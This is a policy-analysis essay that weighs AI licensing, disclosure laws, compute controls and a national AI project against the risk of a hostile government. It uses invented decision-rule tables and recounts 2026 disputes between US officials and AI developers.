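The invented scores below rate three institutions, each against having no new institution under the same controller. Discretionary licensing lets officials decide case by case which frontier models companies may release. A disclosure law makes developers publish safety information. Public testing capacity is a government institute that can evaluate models itself.

| | Faithful | Indifferent | Hostile |
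|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary licensing | 100 | 10 | −150 |
| Disclosure law | 40 | 15 | −5 |
| Public testing capacity | 60 | 5 | −40 |
| No new institution | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the probabilities of the three controllers are 60%, 25% and 15%, the expected value of licensing is 60 + 2.5 − 22.5 = 40. The best scores in the three columns are 100, 15 and 0, so the disclosure law's regrets are 60, 0 and 5, and the largest is 60.

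| Measure | Licensing | Disclosure | Testing | No institution | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, 15% hostile | 40 | 27 | 31.25 | 0 | Licensing |
| Expected value, 25% hostile | 15 | 22.5 | 21.25 | 0 | Disclosure |
| Worst score (maximin) | −150 | −5 | −40 | 0 | No institution |
| Largest regret (minimax regret) | 150 | 60 | 40 | 100 | Testing |

The second row moves ten percentage points from the faithful controller to the hostile one and leaves the indifferent controller at 25%. Each of the four options ranks first in one row of the table.

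Satisficing gives different answers depending on the minimum. If an institution must never do harm, the minimum is 0, and only the option of having no institution meets it under all three controllers. If the minimum is 15, the disclosure law meets it under two controllers, licensing and testing each meet it under one, and having no institution never does. If the minimum is 80, only licensing meets it under any controller. People can therefore choose a minimum that gives the result they want, unless they have to justify it before they see the scores.

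Expected value depends in a similar way on the chance of a hostile controller. If the indifferent share stays at 25% and *h* is the hostile share, the expected values are

- licensing: 77.5 − 250*h*
- testing: 46.25 − 100*h*
- disclosure: 33.75 − 45*h*

Licensing leads until *h* reaches about 21%, testing leads from there to about 23%, and disclosure leads above that. Each extra percentage point of hostile control lowers licensing's score by 2.5 points but disclosure's by only 0.45.

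The evidence on American politics suggested a 20% to 40% chance of a hostile but removable controller, so the most likely estimates lie on both sides of these switching points. Choosing disclosure instead of licensing loses 2.75 points if the true figure is 20%, while choosing licensing instead of disclosure loses 38.25 points if it is 40%. With these scores, a person who believes the range but can't narrow it has a good reason to choose disclosure.

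### What "robust" depends on

The choice of rule would hardly matter if one institution had the best score under every controller. McPhail and colleagues found that rules tend to rank options differently when the options do well in different scenarios and the rules use different parts of the table. Maximin, for example, uses only each option's lowest score, while expected value uses all of its scores.

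The choice of scenarios also matters. Leaving out the hostile column would cut licensing's largest regret from 150 to 5 and make it the choice under minimax regret. Adding a column can also change the result. Suppose that under an authoritarian successor licensing scores −400, disclosure −10 and testing −120. Testing's largest regret rises from 40 to 120 while disclosure's stays at 60, so disclosure becomes the choice under minimax regret.

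Removing an option that would not have been chosen can change which option minimax regret selects. If lawmakers rule out licensing before the analysis begins, the best score under a faithful controller drops from 100 to 60, and the largest regret for disclosure falls from 60 to 20. The largest regret for testing stays at 40, because it occurs under a hostile controller. Minimax regret therefore switches from testing to disclosure, although neither institution has changed. Many decision theorists consider this a defect, and expected value and maximin don't have it.

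Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) suspect in *Tough enough?* that satisficing relies on hidden probabilities, although it seems to avoid arguments about probability. Counting the scenarios in which an option succeeds gives every scenario equal weight. The table above has three scenarios, so a hostile controller would get a weight of one third, more than twice the 15% in the first calculation. Splitting the faithful column into slow and fast AI progress would reduce that weight to a quarter, even if the analyst had learned nothing new about politics.

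Analysts can also count probability estimates instead of scenarios. Suppose a committee agrees only that the hostile share is between 0% and 40%, with the indifferent share still at 25%. Licensing has the highest expected value across 52% of that range and disclosure across 43%. But if the committee wants an expected value of at least 20, disclosure meets that standard across 76% of the range and licensing across 58%.

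Mogensen and Thorstad compare these two methods to voting systems, with each probability estimate as a voter. Counting the estimates on which an option comes first is like an ordinary election, in which each person votes for one candidate. Counting the estimates on which it is good enough is like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Approval voting has the advantage that similar candidates don't take votes from each other, so adding a second, nearly identical disclosure law couldn't make licensing win. Both methods still give every estimate from 0 to 40% equal weight. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that this may be acceptable if no single estimate is correct, but they aren't sure this defence will persuade people.

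Analysts who call an AI governance goal robust should state the decision rule, scenarios and options they used and, for satisficing, the minimum they set.

### The paralysis objection

Maximin rejected the disclosure law over a possible loss of 5, even though it would bring a benefit of 40 under a faithful controller. Almost any institution that can do much good can also do some harm in the wrong hands, so maximin will reject almost all such institutions if having no institution scores zero. The precautionary approach that Vermeule criticises gives the same result because, according to Harvard Law School's summary, its followers treat possible abuse by officials as certain.

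In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) argues that strict precaution forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. Long trials of new medicines protect patients from dangerous drugs but also keep good drugs from people who need them. A rule against creating any serious risk would forbid both the trials and going without them. Sunstein thinks people find the rule usable only because they notice some risks and overlook others. Someone who worries about a politicised AI regulator may overlook what developers could do without one, while someone who worries about AI may overlook who will run the regulator later.

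*Optimal Abuse of Power* (Vermeule, 2015) applies similar reasoning to government agencies. The people who designed modern American regulation worried as much about private abuses, such as price-fixing by monopolies, as about official ones. They gave agencies broad powers to restrain companies and accepted that officials would sometimes misuse them. Preventing every misuse would also require inspectors and prosecutors, who could abuse their own powers. Vermeule concludes that the best achievable amount of official abuse is greater than zero.

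In *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, Vermeule finds this idea in the *Federalist Papers*, where James Madison wrote that any power to do good "involves a discretion which may be misapplied and abused". The argument shows why lawmakers shouldn't demand zero abuse, but not how much abuse an AI regulator's benefits would justify.

The zeros in the bottom row of the worked example are a baseline and don't mean that inaction is safe. To include the harm from inaction, an analyst can measure every outcome relative to today's conditions. Suppose that without a new institution, AI accidents and the abuse of private power would do 80 units of harm under a faithful government, 120 under an indifferent one and 90 under a hostile one. The indifferent government does worst because it ignores both problems, while the hostile one restrains companies that threaten it. Subtracting each government's figure from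 every score in its column gives the following table.

| | Faithful | Indifferent | Hostile | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretionary licensing | 20 | −110 | −240 | −240 |
| Disclosure law | −40 | −105 | −95 | −105 |
| Public testing capacity | −20 | −115 | −130 | −130 |
| No new institution | −80 | −120 | −90 | −120 |

Under maximin, the disclosure law now ranks first. Without a new institution, the worst case is an indifferent government, and the law makes that case 15 points less bad. The satisficing choice can change in the same way. If the minimum is −110, only the disclosure law meets it under all three controllers.

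Expected value and minimax regret rank the options as before. The new losses lower every score in a column by the same amount, so the gaps between options don't change. Both rankings already reflected the harm from inaction, because each institution's benefit included preventing it.

Maximin can still favor having no institution even when the harm from inaction is counted. The figure of 90 leaves out what a hostile government would do with the police and the courts. If those abuses raised it to 200, every option would have its worst score under the hostile controller, and having no institution would again rank first, with −200 against −205 for disclosure. Following maximin would then mean giving up 40 points under a faithful government and 15 under an indifferent one to gain 5 under a hostile one.

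Sunstein suggests in the 2024 article that, before following maximin, people should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. The disclosure law adds only 5 to the harm in the worst case, which counts against using maximin to reject it. Licensing adds 150, so rejecting it is much easier to defend, even though doing so gives up a benefit of 100.

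Economists often object that maximin makes sense only for people with an infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, answers that the objection fails when nobody can assign probabilities, but he thinks such cases are rare in regulation and that officials can more often agree on at least a range of probabilities. He calls maximin a terrible idea for regulation in general, but finds it attractive in a few situations, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. Permanent tyranny is very bad, so the argument for maximin in that case depends on how probable it is and how much an AI regulator would add to the risk.

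### Weights among political opponents

Two parties may agree about the damage a hostile controller could do but disagree about which party's presidents are likely to be hostile. Suppose each party sees a 5% chance of a hostile controller under its own presidents and a 50% chance under the other party's. Both put the chance of an indifferent controller at 25%. The table gives the expected value of each institution, using the original scores.

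| | Governing party's view of the current term | Opposition's view of the current term | Either party's view if each has an even chance of governing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hostile controller | 5% | 50% | 27.5% |
| Discretionary licensing | 65 | −47.5 | 8.75 |
| Disclosure law | 31.5 | 11.25 | 21.4 |
| Public testing capacity | 41.25 | −3.75 | 18.75 |
| No new institution | 0 | 0 | 0 |

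If the governing party set the weights for the current term, it would choose licensing, which the opposition considers worse than nothing. Lawmakers could instead judge each institution by the more pessimistic party's figures. They would then choose disclosure, the only institution with a positive value on the opposition's estimates. But this method rewards exaggeration, since an opposition that claimed a 75% chance of a hostile controller could make even the disclosure law look worthless. Mogensen and Thorstad also object that rules like this one base the choice on the most extreme estimates and ignore the moderate ones.

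Lawmakers could also make the choice without knowing which side will govern. Vermeule, writing in The Yale Law Journal in 2001, defined a "veil of ignorance rule" as one that suppresses self-interest by leaving decision-makers uncertain about who will gain or lose. An AI law could create such a veil if its powers began only after the next presidential election. If each party expected an even chance of winning, both would expect a 27.5% chance of a hostile controller and rank disclosure first, without having to change their opinions of each other.

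An institution that lasts for decades may not need a delay. Vermeule (2001) observes that people deciding for their descendants may not know whose interests to favour if the consequences lie far enough ahead. A party that expects to govern about half the time over the next forty years is in a similar position. But elected politicians may care much more about the next four years than about the following thirty-six, in which case this uncertainty would have little effect.

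The veil also depends on close elections. If one party expects to win 80% of the time, it puts the chance of a hostile controller at 14% and values licensing at 42.5. The other party puts the chance at 41% and values licensing at −25, so the two disagree again. Delaying the powers is also risky, because companies might release dangerous models before the law takes effect.

Parties who don't know who will govern can still disagree about AI itself. Suppose one party thinks faithful licensing would prevent a catastrophe and scores it at 200 instead of 100. That party would value licensing at 56.25 and rank it first, even with a 27.5% chance of a hostile controller. The veil also doesn't protect people whom both parties are willing to neglect. For example, both parties might accept a licensing body that favoured large developers if those developers gave money to both.

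Analysts have no special authority to settle these disagreements. They can publish the switching points, such as the 21% and 23% in the worked example, so that each legislator can see which choice follows from their own estimate. Legislators should set the weights themselves and give their reasons in public, since voters can hold them responsible for the result.

Legislators may be able to improve the law before they agree on the ideal institution. The political theorist Jon Elster doubts, for example, that anyone can calculate whether constitutional judges should serve six years or eight. Vermeule replies that designers can often tell whether a small change would help, even when they don't know the best arrangement. In the example above, both parties consider the disclosure law better than nothing during the current term, so they could pass it now and keep arguing about licensing.

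## Powers to license, block or halt AI development

In 2026, American officials began doing some of the work of the hypothetical licensing body in the last example, without a licensing law. They barred one AI developer from government business, forced it to withdraw two models and delayed another company's release. These events are the closest thing so far to a test of how a president might use a legal power to block models.

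### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put a clause permitting "any lawful use" into every AI contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, a law for obtaining goods essential to national defence, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

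Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

The Pentagon's reasons came from a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war and that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. AFPI, a conservative think tank that backed the government in court, argues that a company embedded in military systems can't expect to keep a private veto over lawful operations. This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. But it supports choosing another supplier more than cutting Anthropic off from every military contractor.

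The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California district court | Ruled for Anthropic while the case continued |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | California district court | Final judgment for Anthropic |
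| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upheld the designation, two to one |

In August, the California judge, Rita Lin, found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and nobody disputed that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the military installed it. Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the formal designation to say that the two sides were very close to a deal.

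The appeals court gave more weight to the war then under way. In April it contrasted the military's needs with a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. Anthropic had presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

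The wording of the two laws explains much of the difference between the final rulings. Lin applied a law about the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. The appeals court majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of that narrower law. But the court applied a 2018 law that also covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that motive doesn't matter, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the military will need new versions. The majority also found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy.

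Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

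### Export controls and informal approval

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough to be covered, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Under a separate clause, nothing in that part of the order authorised mandatory licensing.

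Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that giving someone remote access to software was not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. One of Anthropic's customers sued, claiming that the letter exceeded the department's authority.

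On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. According to DW, it lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic made commitments that included proactively detecting and addressing security risks.

Officials had reason to worry about these models, which could find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Another company had reported a way around the safeguards. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as narrow and says it exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) mentions a report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That report has only one source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the issue. Froman's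 *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* adds two other explanations in circulation: that Anthropic had shared a model with a South Korean telecoms company without permission, and that the administration was continuing its quarrel with Anthropic. The government didn't publish the letter, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

In late June, the government then asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to approved partners at first. This was the first time it had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* confirms that the preview of 26 June was limited at the government's request. About 20 companies took part, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The broad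 release came on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

OpenAI's treatment is evidence that the June controls were not only revenge, because officials had no similar public quarrel with OpenAI. But the Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI agreed partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The government may have had a real security concern and also benefited from the fear its earlier actions had created.

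Officials finished the voluntary framework by their August deadline but didn't publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and leaves out open ones, which anyone can download. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art".

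The Center for American Progress warns that, under secret rules, an administration could give its own party's national committee early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other party's. It doesn't claim this has happened. It also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar, so the June controls are not a clear case of misuse. The designation of Anthropic is stronger evidence of misuse because a court examined the record and found retaliation, although the appeals court, in the case before it, disagreed about the motive.

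### What officials can do without a licensing law

The 2026 record supports both sides of the argument about licensing. Opponents can point out that officials used their broad discretion against a company they disliked. Supporters can answer that refusing to pass an AI law didn't prevent this, because officials relied on procurement and export laws that Congress had written for other purposes.

The abuse of discretion is a reason to raise the estimated probability of a hostile controller. The improvised measures provided a substitute for a licensing law within days, which supports the replaceability argument and so lowers the estimate of how much harm such a law would add.

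But the substitutes were less powerful than a licensing law might be. The Pentagon's designation could keep Anthropic out of military work but didn't stop it from selling Claude to the public. Export controls took two models off the market only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. A developer with better identity checks could have kept serving Americans. The legal basis was also doubtful enough to invite a lawsuit. A statute that clearly allowed officials to block a model would remove both limits.

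Courts can be too slow to check a short restriction. Lin first ruled for Anthropic 27 days after the February announcements, which is fast for a court. But the export controls lasted 18 days, and OpenAI's broad release came 13 days after its limited preview. An administration could therefore delay a company's product for two or three weeks, perhaps during an election campaign or a rival's launch, and lift the order before any judge had ruled.

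### A legal power to block models

Anthropic still wants the government to have the power to block models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed regulating frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outside testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model if it judged, based on the tests, that the risk was unacceptable.

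The proposal includes some protection against political abuse. The power would cover only the four dangers, and officials would need an outside assessment before using it. Amodei also asks for measures against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but doesn't specify them in the essay.

The limit to four dangers wouldn't have prevented the June 2026 controls on Anthropic, because cyberattacks are one of the four. The outside assessment might have prevented them. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, and independent testers could have checked whether that flaw made the models more dangerous than others on the market. To get around the assessment, a hostile controller would have to find compliant testers, which would be harder if the law assigned testers at random, as the Gujarat experiment did with pollution auditors.

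No rule about releases would have stopped the Pentagon's designation, because the designation didn't concern a release. A hostile president with the power Amodei proposed could still punish a developer through procurement. The new law would protect developers only if Congress also narrowed the older powers.

A hostile government's existing powers greatly affect the misuse discount, which should count only the harm a law adds. Suppose a hostile government can already do 300 units of harm to AI developers and the public, and a new blocking power would add another 100. If the benefit under a faithful controller is 100 and the chance of a hostile one is 30%, the power is worth 70 − 30 = 40. Now suppose the same law also bars officials from restricting AI models in any other way, and its safeguards limit a hostile government to 150 units of harm in total. The added harm is then 150 − 300 = −150,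 so the law does some good even under a hostile controller and is worth 70 + 45 = 115.

The second figure depends on judges enforcing the ban and on officials obeying them. A faithful government might also need the older powers in an emergency that the new law didn't foresee. Still, the example gives opponents of licensing a reason to support a narrow statute, because a hostile government could do 300 units of harm under existing law.

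The standard for blocking a model matters as much as the list of dangers. Hoefer describes two possible standards. Officials could block a model only if it gives an adversary something that isn't available elsewhere, or they could block any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. The second standard is easier to apply, and it may prevent harm that nobody can undo once an ability has spread. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that officials could call dangerous, so a hostile controller could block a critic's model and approve an equally capable one from an ally. The first standard would require officials to explain what makes the blocked model different.

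A hostile controller may be able to extract favours just by threatening to refuse approval, and outsiders would see only the approval that follows. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly demanding control over a model's outputs as a condition of its release. The best protection is to require officials to publish every condition they attach and to make unpublished conditions unenforceable. Even then, a company that wants to release its product quickly may give in to a secret demand.

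In November 2026 Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading developers, and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

A power over training could prevent disasters that a power over releases would miss, such as a dangerous model escaping or being stolen before launch. It is also easier to abuse, because independent testers can examine a finished model and dispute a decision to block it, but when officials block a training run, there is no model to examine and any dispute is about a forecast. The waiting period is less open to abuse if it applies to everyone and ends on a fixed date, because officials then make no decisions about particular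 companies.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026. The accusation is plausible whatever Amodei's motives are, because large developers can afford tests and waiting periods that might ruin a smaller rival. A threshold based on computing power would exempt most small companies, but it would apply to a newcomer just as it became a serious competitor. Sacks's objection doesn't settle whether the models are dangerous, and it also applies to the administration's own arrangement, in which three of the largest developers commented on a secret framework that smaller ones had no chance to read. If the rules were published, newcomers could at least see whether their rivals were favoured.

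### Control of computing power and an international halt

Some researchers think blocking individual models won't be enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls for an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional capacity to restrict dangerous AI development around the world. Governments would build this capacity first and later use it to jointly halt frontier development.

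Controlling computing power is an obvious way to restrict or halt AI development. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which officials can count and locate more easily than they can track software or ideas. A government that knew where the chips were could inspect data centres, limit what they trained, and shut them down if necessary.

The "Draconian measures" essay by thedavidsj argues that strict control of chips would intrude on ordinary users and might increase the risk of lasting tyranny by more than it reduced the risk from AI.

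The strength of this argument depends on how many computers the controls would cover. Controls on only the few dozen largest data centres would intrude very little on most people. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, officials would have to lower the computing threshold by a factor of 32 over five years to keep preventing the same models. Controls that began with giant data centres might then reach universities and ordinary firms. Supporters of an Off Switch would have to show either that a halt could also slow research into more efficient training or that the threshold could stop falling before the controls became oppressive.

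A hostile controller would gain less from a power to halt all AI development than from a power to stop particular companies. A general halt hurts the controller's allies as well as its critics, whereas selective control would let it shut down an opponent's data centre and leave an ally's running. The most dangerous use would be a secret exemption, in which a government enforced the halt on everyone else but kept training its own models, leaving it without competitors. Inspectors from rival countries might detect this, which is a reason to prefer an international power to halt development over a purely national one.

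An international agreement also changes the question of who is in control, because authoritarian governments already rule some of the countries that would have to take part. The chance that at least one controller is authoritarian is therefore close to 100%, and the agreement has to work anyway. It could do so if every party can detect violations and no party can use the agreement against people in another country. It would protect citizens much less from their own government, because foreign inspectors would be looking for illegal training rather than the persecution of dissidents.

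A licensing body does useful work every year, while an Off Switch may do nothing for decades before it prevents a disaster. A hostile controller, however, could misuse the switch's records and inspectors at any time. Suppose that halting AI in an emergency would bring a benefit of 1,000, a hostile controller would do 100 of added harm in each term, and there is a 20% chance of such a controller. If the chance of needing a halt in a given term is 10%, the switch is worth 0.8 × 0.1 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 for that term. If the chance is 2%, it is worth −4. The two sides can therefore agree about politics and still disagree about the switch because they disagree about how likely AI is to require a halt.

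Keeping a halt in place is harder than starting one, since every later government has to maintain it. If five governments had to cooperate and each had an independent 10% chance per term of abandoning the agreement, the probability that all five would keep to it would be 59% over one term and 21% over three. The others might bring a defector back with threats or sanctions, but a halt that depends on lasting political agreement still has a weakness that a temporary delay doesn't.

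### A single government-led project

Barnett and Scher also describe a US national project, in which the government races to develop advanced AI and tries to control its development worldwide. They consider the danger of this approach unacceptable. A less aggressive version would merge the leading American developers into one public project, perhaps with allied countries as partners. Its supporters hope that it would end the race between companies, protect models from theft, and let a single management team stop work when tests went badly.

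The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between a body that permits AI development and one that also owns the resulting systems. A licensing body is the first kind. It can refuse permission, but the developers still hold the models, so whoever controls the body needs a developer to supply a model before they can use it. The managers of a public project, which is the second kind, would hold the models themselves.

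A hostile controller of a licensing body can keep a technology from critics or sell approvals for favours. If the institution owns the project, a hostile controller could use the world's most capable AI systems for surveillance, propaganda, cyberattacks or the kinds of coup that Forethought describes. Nobody outside the project would have comparable systems, so the same harm would be harder to do by other means, and outsiders could not use such systems to defend themselves.

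In the invented figures below, the project would bring 50% more benefit than a licensing body but ten times as much added harm. The chance of a hostile controller is 20% in both cases.

| | Body that permits | Project that owns |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit under a faithful controller | 100 | 150 |
| Added harm under a hostile controller | 100 | 1,000 |
| Expected value | 60 | −80 |
| Break-even probability | 50% | 13% |

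The table assumes that the institution doesn't affect who takes power. This is unlikely to hold for the project, because a ruler who controlled it would be more likely to stay in office and would have more to lose by leaving. If the project raised the chance of a hostile controller from 20% to 22%, and such a ruler would do 3,000 units of harm by other means, the project's value would fall from −80 to −163.

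Supporters can reply that a benefit of 150 is far too low if the project would prevent human extinction. With the original 20% chance of a hostile controller, the project would be worth more than the licensing body if its benefit were above 325. Someone who thinks competition between companies will probably end in disaster could easily accept a figure that high. But they would need to show that a licensing body couldn't also slow the race between companies, and that a national project wouldn't replace it with a race between countries.

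Public ownership would remove a private company's power to refuse the government, which Anthropic used in its dispute with the Pentagon. That power is a weak check, and AFPI would say an illegitimate one. Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, since it couldn't see how the military used Claude, and Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had many other suppliers. But the refusal made the disagreement public, so judges and voters could consider it. If the government had owned Claude, only its own employees could have raised the same objection, and their superiors could have fired them.

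The dispute also shows how easily one kind of body can turn into the other. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to take the use of a model that the government didn't own. A licensing body could get the same result by approving a model only if the government received an unrestricted copy. A law that relies on Carlsmith's distinction should therefore bar the licensing body from demanding access for any purpose except testing.

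Private ownership is also dangerous, because a company with a long lead over its rivals might seize power itself or capture the state. Amodei worries that soon neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of AI, and wants checks on both. The case for public ownership is stronger if one developer is about to gain such a lead, because the choice is then between a single private owner and a single public one. It is much weaker while several companies remain close together, because each limits what the others can do.

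### The risk of having no such powers

People who reject all three goals because of a possible hostile controller have to say who would stop a dangerous model. Amodei supported disclosure laws in 2025 but now considers them insufficient. Disclosure can reveal that a model would help someone make a biological weapon, but officials need a legal way to intervene if the developer decides to release it anyway. Once people have downloaded an open model, nobody can recall every copy.

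Developers sometimes hold back by choice. In April 2026 Anthropic first offered Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work instead of releasing it to everyone. But a voluntary system works only as long as every leading developer cooperates, and the one most willing to take risks is the least likely to. Holding back can also cost a developer revenue, because customers can move to a rival that releases its model sooner.

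Some of the administration's strongest critics accept this argument. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic objected to the government's order and, in the same statement, called for a statutory power to block unsafe models. Both had reason to fear a hostile president but still preferred a limited legal power to no legal power.

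Their position makes sense if officials will intervene anyway. Froman notes that, without comprehensive AI legislation, the government can regulate developers effectively only by stretching other laws. In an emergency, frightened officials would probably stretch them further. The choice is then between a power that Congress designed beforehand and one that officials improvise under pressure. There would be less reason to want the statute if the courts could be trusted to stop such improvisation, but the conflicting rulings of 2026 make that trust hard to justify.

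### What would decide the case for each goal

The case for a power to block models is strongest if it replaces the improvised powers instead of adding to them, which would require Congress to amend the procurement and export laws as well as write a new one. The case also depends on whether developers can get a court ruling within days, because a short delay can do most of its damage before an ordinary case begins. If Congress kept the older powers and gave the new agency broad discretion, the objection that a hostile controller could misuse them would be strong at the 20% to 40% risk that the evidence suggests for the United States.

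The case for controlling computing power depends less on the exact chance of a hostile government than on the chance that the world will need a halt and the size of the smallest data centre that the controls must reach. Someone who expects dangerous models to need huge data centres for many years can support an Off Switch with fairly little fear of its effects on ordinary people, but should reconsider if small clusters of chips become sufficient.

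Of the three options, a single government-led project needs the most favourable assumptions. Its benefit must be several times that of a licensing body, and someone outside the executive must be able to stop its controller from using the systems against the public. Dividing authority between countries or branches of government might provide that check, but nobody has tried this with advanced AI. Until someone shows that it would work, the project is the hardest option to defend for a country that may elect a hostile government, and the hardest to regain control of if it does.

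## Disclosure laws, whistleblower protection and public expertise

Many people who wouldn't trust officials with the power to block AI models would still support a law requiring developers to publish safety information. A report can't keep a product off the market, so a hostile controller seems to have little to gain from such a law. In the earlier worked example, which used invented scores, a disclosure law did 5 units of added harm under a hostile controller, while discretionary licensing did 150. California and New York have passed real disclosure laws, and their wording gives a better idea than those scores of what officials could do with them.

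### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, places its main duties on companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

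Under both laws, these companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model. The two states require identical frameworks and reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The companies must also send the state confidential reports on safety incidents and on the risks of using their models internally.

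| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who can sue for the main penalties | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
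| Can the office add reporting duties? | No | Yes |

New York also has a requirement close to registration. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which must contain whatever information the office requires. A hostile office could keep calling a critic's statement incomplete. But the law doesn't expressly give the office power to reject statements, and the fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, which a company of this size could easily pay.

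The office may gain more influence by negotiating. A National Law Review article about an earlier version of the law predicted that the department would make detailed document requests and seek consent orders requiring companies to change how they operate. A disclosure law could then give officials some of the power they would have under a licensing law.

### Selective enforcement and non-enforcement

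A hostile attorney general could sue a critical company for making a misleading statement about risk or departing from its own framework. If most companies depart from their frameworks in small ways, the attorney general could pursue only the disfavoured ones. But the company would not have to pay anything until a judge agreed, and it could keep selling its models in the meantime. By contrast, the export controls of June 2026 took Anthropic's models off the market before any court had ruled. The threat of an investigation might still make a company more cautious about criticising officials.

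An indifferent attorney general may be a bigger problem. Nobody else can sue for the main penalties in either state, so a developer could stop publishing and face no consequences.

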